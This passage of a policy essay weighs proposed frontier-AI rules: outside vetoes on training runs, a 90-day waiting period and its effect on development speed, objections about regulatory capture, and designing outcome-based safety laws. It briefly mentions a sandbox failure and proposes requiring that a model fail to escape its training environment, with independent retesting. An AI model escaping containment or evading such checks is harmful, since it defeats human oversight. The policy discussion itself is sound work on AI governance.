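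The first three measures are administrative. The power to block training is stronger because it gives someone outside the company a veto over its executives. It would work like the second key to a training lock if officials had the expertise to use it and could act before the run began.

The waiting period is the easiest part to enforce, since an inspector can check a date. It also has a greater effect as research speeds up. If a company needs *g* days to develop each much stronger model and then has to wait *w* days, the number of models it can develop per year is

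365 / (*g* + *w*).

With a 90-day wait, a company that needs a year per model slows by about 20%. One that needs only 90 days slows by half, and no company can exceed about four models a year, however fast its research becomes. The phrase "much stronger" leaves a loophole, because a company could release a series of improvements that are each too small to trigger the wait, unless the law counted their combined effect.

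### The case against them

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The worry is reasonable, because established companies can use costly rules to keep out competitors. If compliance costs $25 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but about 0.1% for one earning $20 billion.

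New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which protects small companies but doesn't remove that difference among the large ones. Amodei's stake in the outcome doesn't prove that his proposals are bad. A waiting period would slow the leading companies most, because they are the ones building much stronger models. Regulatory capture could just as easily produce rules that are too weak, with companies supporting laws that require only the documents they already publish.

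Another objection is that technical standards become obsolete. A law written in June 2026 might have required OpenAI's sandbox, which failed in July. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related concern in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

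The needlestick law is a partial model for AI legislation. It required employers to consider safer devices as they became available, without mandating one manufacturer's design. An AI law could require a safety result and let the company choose the design. For example, it could require that a developer's strongest existing model fail to escape from any environment used to train its successor, and that an outside team repeat the test.

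Legislators also have far less evidence about AI safeguards than health regulators had about needles, so they could easily repeat the mining law's mistake of requiring something that sounds sensible but prevents no harm. This is a reason to begin with narrow requirements that are easy to test. For example, a law could require the software that starts frontier training jobs to reject any job with live internet access. This appears practical, since OpenAI says it already trains without such access, and an inspector could test the software by submitting a harmless job that breaks the rule.
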